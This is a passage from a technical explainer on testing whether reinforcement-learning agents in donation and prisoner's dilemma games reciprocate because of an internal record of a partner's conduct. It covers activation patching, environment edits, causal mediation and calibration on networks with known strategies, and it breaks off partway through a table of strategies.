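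Cao then added the probe's weight vector for a corridor to the agent's memory during an episode. This slightly shifted the agent's action probabilities at that step but did not redirect the agent. Of the three corridor vectors, only the one for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect on the probabilities than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

Cao thinks the most likely explanation is that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's goal, while the policy uses other directions. The example with u and v shows that this can happen, but the experiment leaves several other explanations open.

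- **The steering may have been too weak or too brief.** The post reports one strength, while Bush and colleagues found that success depended heavily on strength. They also repeated their main intervention at every step.
- **New observations may have corrected the injected belief.** The partner remained in view, so the agent could see which way it was really going.
- **Redirection may have been the wrong outcome to look for.** The agent's own goal was fixed. A belief that the partner was heading for the same corridor might sensibly make it wait at the entrance, without changing where it went.
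- **The agent may not have used the information.** It could avoid many collisions by reacting to the partner's current position, with no need to predict a destination.

The high probe score doesn't rule out the last explanation. By the fifth step the partner may already have been near its corridor, so a probe on the current observation might have done just as well. Cao also points out that the decoded goal could reflect the network's own tendencies, because the agents shared weights.

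Whole-state patching would narrow these possibilities. Researchers could record one episode in which the partner heads left and another in which it heads right, then copy the agent's entire memory from one to the other at the same step. If the agent's waiting and movement didn't change, it probably wouldn't be using any stored belief about the partner at that point. If they did change, the agent might be using such a belief, and the probe's vector would be a likely reason the steering failed, although other differences between the episodes, also copied with the memory, could explain the change.

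In Overcooked, Cao added a probe's vector for "dish" to an agent's 64-number state. The team's score fell by 20 points, but Cao could not establish why. Damaging the network could also lower the score, so the drop doesn't show what the vector represented in the policy.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Patching can also suggest that a policy uses information when it doesn't. Suppose an ignorer has two units. The first holds the partner's trace, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 throughout ordinary play, although the policy would respond if it changed:

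π(give) = sigmoid(−2.94 + 10 × second unit).

The target episode leaves the units at (0.375, 0) and the source episode leaves them at (0.875, 0). The agent gives with probability 0.05 in both. The two states differ only in the first unit, but that also makes them differ along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. Patching the target along this direction changes both units, to (0.625, 0.25), and raises the agent's probability of giving to 0.39. The agent appears to respond to its partner's record, but no partner could have caused this increase, because the second unit never changes during play.

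Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction correlates with the variable through its disconnected part and affects the output through its dormant part. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that maximises the patch's effect, since that search can combine the two parts by itself.

The remedy is to copy the whole state at the same place. Here that leaves the agent's giving at 0.05, because the source state also has a 0 in its second unit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison for an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, in which the language model GPT-2 had to work out which of two named people was receiving something. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

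A direction with a larger effect than the whole state is suspect but may still be genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state at its location. Other activity there may normally offset part of a genuine direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore validated the direction by examining its role in the computation as well as its effect on the answer.

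Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they think such patches reveal real facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues test a patch by removing the part of its direction that the next weights ignore, then checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues argue that this test would also reject good explanations, because a network's natural activity usually varies in ways that the next layer ignores.

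Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three units hold x, 0 and x, and its output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output comes entirely from the third unit. Patching that unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After the removal step, the patch yields only 1.8, so the test appears to reject the unit the network uses. But the removal also shortened the direction, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. When the direction is rescaled to that length, the patch brings the output to 5. The example therefore doesn't support the objection, though the general point about ignored variation still holds.

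The reply's empirical criticism is stronger. In the disputed layers, patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets the original task right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, whereas Makelov and colleagues had measured partial shifts in the model's preference. A study of an agent could avoid this disagreement by reporting both how much its action probabilities shift and how often its most likely action changes.

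### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

The result of a patch can also depend on which episode receives it. Suppose an agent keeps its partner's record in two memory vectors and gives with probability 0.9 or 0.1. One version of the agent gives with probability 0.9 only when both vectors hold a good record, while another does so when at least one of them does.

| Patch to one of the two vectors | Both needed | Either enough |
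|---|---|---|
| Good record copied into a bad episode | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.9 |
| Bad record copied into a good episode | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would find that the vector controls giving completely or not at all, depending on the direction chosen. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between the two results an interaction. With the patched vector listed first, it is

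I = π(good, good) − π(good, bad) − π(bad, good) + π(bad, bad),

which is 0.8 when both vectors are needed and −0.8 when either is enough.

Interactions arise in transformers because information can bypass any component that an experimenter patches. The same can happen in an agent with several layers or memory vectors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activations, or when the rest of the network responds almost linearly. They also ranked the components of language models by their effects in each patching direction. For GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed by a single word. With less similar inputs, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 on one task in a larger version of GPT-2.

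They recommend treating the interaction as information about the mechanism rather than trying to remove it. For a donation agent, that means patching in both directions and starting with histories that differ by one recent gift. Older gifts have so little weight in the contribution trace that changing one may not measurably affect behaviour.

A copied value can also be wrong for its new setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns of this and advises combining patching with ablation and with patches to unrelated states. As with resampling ablation, both states should come from the same round.

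The problem is worse when researchers test a proposed mechanism by keeping its components and replacing everything else, because the components they keep then compute from altered inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized sets of components that automated methods had found in language models. Even when the replacements came from other real inputs, the set that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better standard score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

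On a year-comparison task, using sets that Geng and colleagues had constructed, such errors rose from 4.4% of pairs with real replacements to 53.4% with zeros. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors, and they conclude that the altered surroundings contributed to the mistakes. Someone looking for the units behind an agent's giving should therefore test each candidate set on new episodes, with more than one kind of replacement.

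### Random and mismatched patches

Patching needs a random control for the same reason that ablation does. The usual control is a random vector with the same length as the change made by the real patch. *Encoded Early, Used Late* uses this control when it patches information about a partner's expertise. The control also helps interpret cases where the real patch doesn't affect later layers. If the random vector doesn't affect them either, the network may damp any disturbance at that point. If the random vector does affect them, the failure is specific to the information about expertise.

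That paper measures the effect of a patch by the confidence of a probe on the last layer. A large effect shows that the information travelled through the network, but doesn't alone show that it changed what the model did, so an agent study should measure action probabilities instead.

Dura and colleagues add a second kind of control. They copied activations from a small language model reasoning step by step into runs in which it answered immediately. Activations from the same problem moved the model towards its step-by-step behaviour, activations from different problems had a weaker but noticeable effect, and random activations did not reproduce it. The copied activations therefore seem to have carried something general about reasoning as well as details of the particular problem.

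In the donation game, researchers could similarly patch in the agent's state from an episode with a different partner that had made identical contributions. If the policy responds to the partner's record of contributions, this patch should leave the agent's giving unchanged, and a state from an episode with an unfamiliar partner with a better record should increase it. If both patches change giving by the same amount, the agent is responding to something else about the new partner.

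## How does the policy respond when the partner's past conduct is changed in the environment?

In an environment edit, researchers change one fact in the simulated world, or in what the agent observes, then let the network process the new history as usual and compare its next action with the one it took before. Unlike ablation and patching, this doesn't alter the network's activations directly. Researchers don't have to find the record of the partner's conduct in the hidden state first, so they can't go wrong by choosing an incorrect direction. They can also test things that ablation can't, such as whether an agent responds to its partner's gift or to the income that came with it.

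### Changing one past action

Suppose researchers have recorded three rounds of the donation game in which the partner gave, gave and refused. To measure how the refusal affected the agent, they take four steps:

1. Reset the agent's memory and replay the recording, with both players repeating their recorded actions. Note the agent's probability of giving in round 4.
2. Reset the memory again and replay the recording with one change: in round 3 the partner gives. Update whatever follows directly from the gift, such as the agent's payoff.
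3. Let the network recompute its hidden state from round 3 onwards, and note the new probability.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second.

For the reciprocator, the difference is 0.818 − 0.378 = 0.440. Lowe and colleagues measure causal influence with the same kind of comparison, using messages instead of past actions.

The recomputation in step 3 is necessary because the policy acts on the hidden state h(t), not on the log of the game. If researchers changed the log but kept the old h(t), even a perfect reciprocator would appear to ignore its partner.

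The simulator should also draw the same random numbers in both runs. Setting the same seed doesn't always ensure this, because if the edit makes the simulator draw one extra number, for example to place a new coin on the board, every later draw shifts by one. Using a separate random number generator for each purpose prevents the shift. Comparing the policy's action probabilities rather than its sampled actions also removes the randomness of sampling.

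The size of the effect depends on which round the researchers edit. In a history of three gifts, changing the third to a refusal lowers the reciprocator's probability of giving by 0.440. Changing the second lowers it by 0.195, and changing the first lowers it by 0.087.

*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar comparison in training. Its agents normally receive the average of their neighbours' previous actions. The method replaces that average with a single neighbour's action and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This identifies influential neighbours but doesn't show the direction of the change. An agent that gave more after a refusal could score as high as one that gave less, so a test of reciprocity needs the signed difference.

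### When the partner reacts

If the game continues after the edit, the partner may react to the agent's new action, as it can after an ablation. In two example runs, the agent gave in round 3, while the partner gave in that round of the first run and refused in that round of the second. From round 4, the partner either follows a script and always gives, or plays tit-for-tat. The table shows how much more likely the reciprocator agent is to give in the first run than in the second.

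| Round | Scripted partner | Tit-for-tat partner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 6 | 0.069 | 0.276 |

The difference shrinks against the scripted partner as the agent's memory of round 3 fades, but against tit-for-tat it grows again in round 6, because in round 5 the partner copied the agent's round 4 move. The agent's memory works the same way with both partners. Researchers who looked only at round 6 against tit-for-tat would overestimate fourfold how much of the agent's behaviour came from remembering round 3.

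The combined effect still matters because it determines what a partner gains by giving. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, measures such effects by overriding an agent's actions and using a learned model to predict how the other agents and the environment would respond. Researchers who have the simulator can run the edited episodes directly. They should report the difference in the next action separately from later differences, and use a scripted partner if they want to follow the agent's own response over several rounds.

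### A curve of giving against past contributions

A single edit to the partner's past contributions allows a comparison of the agent's giving under two histories. Repeating the comparison over many histories produces a curve of the agent's giving against its partner's past contributions. Experimental economists draw such curves for people with the strategy method, in which participants state what they would do in each possible situation before learning which one has occurred.

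*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) applied the method to a social dilemma with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so each token contributed cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but gained the group a net 0.6.

The students first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table would count. The other three members' ordinary contributions determined which entry applied, so any entry could affect real earnings. The students played only once, so nobody could contribute in the hope of a later return.

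On average, the students offered more when the others gave more, but the individual tables varied:

- 22 students were conditional cooperators, whose contributions generally rose with those of the others. Four of them matched the others exactly.
- 13 entered zero throughout.
- 6 roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.
- 3 followed other patterns.

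The average curve rises even though almost a third of the students ignored what the others gave. Averaging over separately trained agents could hide a similar split, so researchers should plot a separate curve for each training run.

A summary of a single curve can also mislead. *The determinants of trust*, which reports on large samples in six countries, measures conditional cooperation by the slope of a straight line fitted to each participant's table. A participant who matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave one token less for each additional token the others gave, would have a slope of zero, the same as a participant who never contributed.

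Researchers can measure a trained agent's response to each possible history by running the frozen network through it, resetting the memory between histories, and recording the action probabilities. Three rounds of the donation game allow eight histories, and it is best to look at all eight before choosing the horizontal axis of a plot. After a single gift, for example, the reciprocator gives with probability 0.18, 0.27 or 0.50, depending on whether the gift came in the first, second or third round. Plotting its behaviour against the number of gifts would hide these differences.

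The curve should also hold the agent's own past actions fixed, because many agents tend to repeat themselves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates this tendency from reciprocity in agents built on language models. Let p(CD) be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, with the agent's own action listed first. The two effects are then

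reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)],

persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)].

Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models the paper tested, and in one model, Qwen, reciprocity was negative. The paper warns that researchers often use p(CD) − p(DC) to measure reciprocity, although it equals persistence minus reciprocity. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC, 0.7 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0.3 after DD. Its reciprocity is 0.2 and its persistence is 0.4, but p(CD) − p(DC) is 0.2, which makes the agent appear to reward defection. Researchers can avoid this confusion by replaying histories with forced actions, which lets them pair each action by the partner with each action by the agent.

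### Separating the act from the payoff

The payoff tracker, which remembers only its income, acts exactly like the reciprocator as long as gifts and income arrive together. The table shows what each agent does in round 4, after the partner has given twice and the researchers have chosen what happens in round 3.

| Round 3 | Reciprocator gives | Payoff tracker gives |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gives, agent receives 3 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
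| Partner refuses, agent receives nothing | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Partner refuses, environment pays agent 3 | 0.378 | 0.818 |
| Partner gives, gift is lost on the way | 0.818 | 0.378 |

The last two rows separate the agents completely. Neither ablation in ordinary play nor patching between ordinary episodes could do this, because the agents differ only in how they fill their memories, which happens before either method intervenes.

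When an agent uses both its income and its partner's record, the edits can also measure how much it relies on each. The agent in the patching example, which weighted its income three times as heavily as its partner's record, would give with probability 0.73 in the third row and 0.50 in the fourth.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built agents that respond only to their own past rewards. They trained one policy to maximise both players' rewards and another to maximise only its own. A rule that they wrote themselves then switches between the two. The agent follows the cooperative policy as long as its average reward is above a threshold,

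T = (1 − α) ρ(CC) + α ρ(CD),

where ρ(CC) is its average reward when both players cooperate, ρ(CD) is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

In the donation game, ρ(CC) is 2 and ρ(CD) is −1, so α = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the agent gives in three rounds while its partner gives once and refuses twice. The agent's average reward is 0, so it stops cooperating. If the environment adds 3 to the agent's reward during one of the refusals, the average rises to 1 and the agent continues to cooperate, even though its partner's behavior is the same.

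Relying on income makes sense when the agent can't see what its partner does. In a game that Peysakhovich and Lerer call Fishery, two players fish from opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 to whoever catches them, but those left alone swim across, mature and become worth 3 to the other player. A player can judge its partner's restraint only from the fish that arrive. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in the long run their income-based rule cooperates with cooperators and makes defection unprofitable, if average rewards don't depend on how the game started.

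The rule works less well in short games with erratic payoffs. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. In the risky version, the opponent loses 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is still 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared their agent with one that judges a partner's actions by their expected consequences. The table shows how much more a partner gained by cooperating with each agent than by defecting.

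| Agent responds to | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past rewards | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Expected consequences of the partner's actions | 2.6 | 2.5 |

In the risky version, the income-based agent often lost nothing when its partner scored, so it was slow to detect the defection. These agents would make good test cases for environment edits, since the researchers know from the switching rule how the agents should respond.

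People also respond to payoffs that nobody intended. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually favoured the roller, one usually produced an even split and one usually favoured the second player, but each could produce any of the three results. The second player could then add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away. The experiment used the strategy method, so the second player gave a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result.

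A selfish result lowered the second player's response by an average of $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Of the 30 people who responded, 11 based their response only on the result, 14 used both the result and the choice of die, and none used the choice alone. The other five always added the full $9. In a separate condition where the roller had no choice of die, a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. An agent study could include a similar condition, in which the environment pays or withholds 3 in rounds where the partner has no choice.

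Which information matters may also depend on how the agent can respond. *To Punish or to Leave* adapted the dice game so that some participants could punish or reward the roller, while others could only keep the roller as a partner or switch to a new one. Its researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both the roller's intention and the result, but leaving would depend only on intention. If an agent can leave its partner as well as refuse to give, a study should measure both.

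### What the agent sees and which partner acted

Researchers can also change what the agent sees without changing what happened. If the partner refuses in round 3 but the agent's observation shows a gift, the reciprocator gives with probability 0.818 and the payoff tracker, which has received nothing, with probability 0.378. Both probabilities match those for the lost gift, because in both cases the agent sees a gift and receives no income. Its next action therefore can't show whether the partner refused or the gift was lost.

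The reverse edit, which changes the partner's act but keeps the agent's observations and rewards the same, is a useful check. The agent's next action probabilities should not change at all. If they do, the simulator is passing the agent information that the researchers didn't know about.

In richer environments, a partner's conduct can affect what the agent observes in several ways. In the orchard described earlier, the agent may see its partner picking apples, and it will also find fewer apples on the trees. Researchers can hide the picking but leave the apples missing, or show the picking but restore the apples. If only restoring the apples changes the agent's behaviour, the agent is responding to the supply of apples rather than to its partner's restraint.

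Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, used selective information in this way with 616 people. Groups of four played nine rounds of a game with the same incentives as Fischbacher and colleagues'. Average contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the maximum when participants saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others had contributed. Contributions also declined faster when participants saw both earnings and contributions than when they saw contributions alone, although they could have worked out their earnings for themselves. An input that adds no new information can still change behaviour, which is a reason to edit each of an agent's inputs separately.

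Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most participants were learning how to earn more, not reacting to unfair partners. Before the main game, 82% of participants had contributed when grouped with computers that played at random and could not benefit. This challenges the view that people show a concern for fairness when their contributions rise with those of others, since some may wrongly believe that matching others earns them more. Similarly, if an agent gave more when its partner had given more, this would show how its giving depends on its partner's, but not why training produced that dependence.

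Another edit swaps two partners' actions in one round, which leaves the total number of gifts unchanged. Suppose partner A has given three times and partner B has refused three times. After the researchers swap the partners' actions in round 3, a reciprocator that keeps a separate trace for each partner becomes less likely to give to A (0.818 before, 0.378 after) and more likely to give to B (0.119 before, 0.500 after). An agent that averages the two traces and applies the same formula responds only to how generous the partners are as a group, so it gives to each with probability 0.438 both before and after the swap.

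The edit can also change what kind of partner acted. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* had people play the same game against a human, a computer or a roulette wheel. They cooperated with the computer about as often as with the human, but defected 16% more against the roulette wheel than against the human.

### Agents with fixed-goal partners

Replacing the whole partner is cruder than changing one of its actions, but more common in published work. Mon-Williams and colleagues, for example, switched partners halfway through an episode. An earlier example is in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, the 2018 paper whose probes predicted which landmarks an agent's partners would cover.

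Three agents had to cover three landmarks in 25 steps without colliding. Their networks had two hidden layers and no memory, so their only information about their partners came from current positions. A linear readout of the first hidden layer predicted a partner's final landmark with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions from the second hidden layer were less accurate, and those from the agent's actions were no better than guessing.

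The researchers then put one trained agent with two fixed-goal partners that each went straight to their own landmark, so the trained agent only had to cover the remaining one. The table shows how often all three landmarks were covered in one training run. The other runs followed a similar pattern.

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
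| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents succeeded in 48% of episodes. They had developed favourite landmarks during training. Agent 3, for example, covered landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes. When the free landmark was an agent's least favourite, the group succeeded in as few as 2% to 3% of episodes.

These results suggest, but do not show, that the agents carried information about their partners' goals and failed to use it, because no agent in the paper combined an informative probe result with a failure to adapt. The main probe results came from agents whose order the researchers had shuffled at the start of every training episode to stop them from relying on fixed roles. Those agents did about as well with fixed-goal partners as with each other. The agents that failed to adapt were trained without shuffling, and their probe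 scores mean little because a probe could predict agent 3's landmark almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. These agents may also have recognised where their partners were going but never learned to take over an unfamiliar landmark.

### Agents with scripted partners in social dilemmas

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tested recurrent agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It had the payoffs of a donation game in which giving lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. During training, the agents received random shares of each other's rewards and had only noisy information about the size of those shares. Baker expected this uncertainty to make them pay attention to how others behaved. In the tests, each agent received only its own reward.

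Each trained agent played ten rounds against a partner that always defected and ten against one that always cooperated. Baker counted how often the agent defected against each partner, and in one analysis classed a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained only on their own reward learned to always defect. Agents trained with shared rewards and uncertainty cooperated with copies of themselves and punished the defector.

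This comparison shows that the agents' behaviour depended on their partner's, but many rules would pass the test. The reciprocator would refuse about 8.8 times against the defector and 2.6 times against the cooperator. The payoff tracker would do the same, because a defecting partner also brings in no income. An agent that copied its partner's first action and repeated it for the rest of the game would show a larger gap, of nine defections, while ignoring everything its partner did after that first action.

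Baker also ran experiments with three agents, in which two, chosen at random, played each round while all three watched. In one test, the agent under study sat out until the last round, then met a partner that had always defected or always cooperated against the third agent. The agent had never received a reward from playing this partner, so its own past rewards could not explain a difference in its response. Agents trained with uncertainty usually treated the partner as it had treated the third agent, while agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do so.

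That test does not show whether the agents were tracking this particular partner or the general level of cooperation in the group. To address this, a second test had an agent play a few rounds with another trained agent, watch that agent play against a constant defector, and then play against both. It cooperated more with its earlier partner, by up to 60% in some training runs, though the distinction was far from perfect. But the agent had earned rewards from only one of the two, so this test also could not separate the effect of payoff from that of the partner's conduct. A combined test would let the agent watch a cooperator and a defector without playing against either, then pair it with each.

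Recent studies use similar partners to test language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models with Advantage Alignment and ran 256 games for each of eight training runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned close to the cooperative payoff with a partner that always cooperated, so they did not exploit it much, and they defected against a partner that always defected. However, as in Baker's first test, the agent's payoffs changed along with the partner's conduct.

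*SODE* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can tell generous partners from extortionate ones over time, and whether they use a stranger's reputation. It reports that instruction-tuned models can stay too cooperative and become easy to exploit, while reasoning models may abandon cooperation for short-term gains. If an agent's giving were plotted against its partner's past contributions, both faults could appear as a nearly flat line, high for instruction-tuned models and low for reasoning models.

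### What an edit leaves open

An environment edit can show that the agent's action depends on an event, but not which internal variable the agent uses to produce that response. Suppose one agent stores its partner's contribution trace as a single number. Another stores the partner's last ten actions in ten units, and its policy adds them up with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The two agents respond almost identically to every edit, and a linear probe can read the trace from either, although only the first holds it in a single unit. Even when an edit produces a strong response, the probe might be reading a copy of the trace that the policy never uses.

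Edits can also put an agent in situations it never met in training. If gifts and income always matched in training, the reward did not determine how the agent would react when they differ. For example, a policy might give with probability sigmoid(am + by − 2), where m is the partner's trace and y is the income trace. Because m and y are equal in ordinary play, any weights a and b that sum to 4 produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The split between a and b may depend on the network's random initial weights, so agents from different training runs could react differently to a lost gift. Researchers should therefore repeat the edit on agents from several training runs before describing an agent as responding to conduct or to income.

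Researchers could also make a few gifts go missing at random during training, so that the agent gets used to mismatches. But reward would then influence how the agent treats lost gifts, and the results would apply only to agents trained that way. Training with varied partners helps with a different problem by making irregular histories of giving less surprising. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for example, pretrained a model on 200,000 games between randomly generated players. Such training would prepare an agent for a partner that refuses unexpectedly, but not for a refusal that comes with a payment.

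A control edit can help show whether the agent would react the same way to any unusual change. Researchers could make an equally unusual change that has nothing to do with the partner, such as altering the background colour, and measure the agent's giving again. If giving changes as much as it did after the lost gift, the first result is weak evidence about how the agent treats its partner.

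## What would count as causal evidence of reciprocity?

The claim to test is that an agent gives more to a partner because that partner gave more, and that it does so using an internal record of the partner's behavior. A study could confirm part of this claim and be wrong about the rest. For example, the agent might respond to the income from a gift, or to the gift itself through a part of its memory that the researchers didn't examine.

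### Six requirements

Evidence for the whole claim would have to meet six requirements, each of which excludes a different explanation:

1. The agent gives more after a gift than after a refusal, and a larger gift has a larger effect. This excludes agents that ignore their partners and agents that exploit generous ones.
2. When conduct and income differ, the response follows conduct. This excludes payoff trackers.
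3. The response is directed at the partner that gave. This excludes agents that become more generous to everyone when gifts are common.
4. The response also occurs with unfamiliar partners. This excludes agents that recognise their training partners and have learned how to treat each one.
5. Copying the record from an episode with a gift into an episode with a refusal reproduces the effect of the gift. This excludes records that the policy never uses.
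6. Holding the record at its refusal value blocks the effect of a gift. This excludes a second route from the partner's conduct to the agent's action.

An agent can adapt well to its partner without any record of the partner's conduct. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" Overcooked agents, which sensed only their own location and orientation and what they were holding, so they never saw their partners, who ranged from reliable to erratic. With new partners, the blind agents averaged 9.43 soups delivered per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. Their only information about a partner came from the results that reached them, much as it does for the payoff tracker.

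An agent can respond to a specific partner only if it can tell its partners apart. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) compares prisoner's dilemma agents that received a code for their opponent's identity with agents that did not. Among agents without the code, lengthening the action history from one round to five or ten did not significantly change mutual cooperation after 200,000 rounds. If an agent meets many partners in turn and receives nothing that identifies them, its failure to treat them differently may be due to its inputs rather than what it learned.

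Researchers need both to copy the record and to hold it fixed, because an agent can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example of an agent with two memory vectors, where a good record in either is enough, copying a good record into one vector reproduces the effect of a gift, but holding that vector at a bad record doesn't block that effect. If the agent needs a good record in both vectors, copying one into a single vector doesn't reproduce the effect, but holding that vector at a bad record blocks it.

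### Total, indirect and direct effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. Activation patching is a variant of this method, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out.

Let x be the partner's last act, with 1 for a gift and 0 for a refusal. Let U(x) be the value of the record after that act, and V(x) the rest of the hidden state. If π(U, V) is the resulting probability of giving, then

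total effect = π(U(1), V(1)) − π(U(0), V(0)),

indirect effect = π(U(1), V(0)) − π(U(0), V(0)),

direct effect = π(U(0), V(1)) − π(U(0), V(0)).

Editing the environment so that the partner gives instead of refusing measures the total effect. Copying only the record from the episode where the partner gives into the one where it refuses measures the indirect effect. Letting the partner give while holding the record at its refusal value measures the direct effect.

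After two gifts from the partner, changing its third act from a refusal to a gift had a total effect of 0.440 on the reciprocator's response. The reciprocator's memory contains only the trace m, so the indirect effect through m is also 0.440 and the direct effect is zero.

The agent in the patching example that relied mostly on its income has the same total effect, but its indirect effect through m is only 0.122, and its direct effect, through income, is 0.354. The total differs from their sum by −0.036, which is the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure. A study should therefore report all three effects.

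The payoff tracker would give the same results as the reciprocator in ordinary play, so researchers should repeat the analysis with a gift that goes missing before it reaches the agent.

Changing how an agent trains can't replace these measurements. In one of his tasks, Allchin gave the agents more informative observations. The agents reached a reward of 0.90, and probes could read the environment's hidden state more accurately. The observations could have raised the reward by improving the agents' record of that state or by making the right action more obvious at each step. Measuring how much of the gain came from the improved record would require intervening on the record itself.

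### Predictions for three agents

The table shows the change in each agent's probability of giving in round 4, compared with an episode in which the partner gave twice and then refused. Half a gift lowers the partner's payoff by 0.5, raises the agent's by 1.5 and counts as x = 0.5. The reciprocator keeps a separate trace for each partner, while the payoff tracker adds income from all sources to a single trace.

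| Change in round 3 or in memory | Ignorer | Reciprocator | Payoff tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gives half | 0 | +0.245 | +0.245 |
| Partner gives | 0 | +0.440 | +0.440 |
| Unfamiliar partner gives | 0 | +0.440 | +0.440 |
| Partner gives, gift goes missing | 0 | +0.440 | 0 |
| Partner refuses, environment pays 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.440 |
| Partner refuses, another partner gives | 0 | 0 | +0.440 |
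| Copy memory from the episode with a gift | 0 | +0.440 | +0.440 |
| Copy memory from the episode with a missing gift | 0 | +0.440 | 0 |
| Partner gives, memory stays at refusal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner gives, memory set to 0.5 in both episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two rows with a missing gift separate the reciprocator from the other two agents. The environment edit shows that the agent responds to conduct, and copying the memory shows that this response depends on the stored number. The missing gift also makes probing more informative. After it, a probe that was perfect in ordinary play would still read the correct trace of 0.875 from the ignorer and the reciprocator, but 0.375 from the payoff tracker.

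The effects measured in trained agents will rarely be exactly zero. Before running the tests, researchers should therefore decide how large an effect would count as evidence, using unrelated edits and random patches to estimate how much giving varies anyway.

### Calibration on networks with known strategies

A test may find no effect because the agent does not reciprocate or because the test does not work. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they have first tried the test on networks whose strategies they already know.

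Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, built suitable networks to study a different question, whether a language model could understand a network from its weights. Each network has 32 recurrent units and 1,218 weights, and plays a repeated game with two actions. Its only inputs are the opponent's previous action and a signal that marks the first round, so its hidden state has to hold anything else it remembers.

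Each network implements a finite state machine, which is a rule with a fixed set of internal states that moves between them according to what the opponent does. Crayton made the networks in three ways:

- A compiler wrote the machine into the weights, leaving its structure visible.
- An obfuscator then reordered and rescaled the hidden units and added padding, without changing what the network does.
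- Gradient descent trained a network on examples of the machine's play.

Crayton checked every network against its machine on all opponent sequences up to a set length and dropped any that failed. Someone calibrating a patching method would therefore know which state the network should be in after any history, and what it should do after a patch moves it to another state. Testing the method on the compiled networks would show whether it works in an easy case, and testing it on the trained ones would show whether it works on solutions that gradient descent finds.

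Familiar strategies also show which histories a study needs to include. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last act. Grim gives until the partner first refuses, then never gives again. Pavlov repeats its own last action if the partner gave and switches if the partner refused. Tit-for-two-tats refuses only after the partner refuses twice in a row. All four give in the first round. The table shows how changing the partner's third act from a refusal to a gift affects each strategy's probability of giving in round 4.

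| Strategy | Partner first gave twice | Partner first gave, then refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always give | 0 | 0 |
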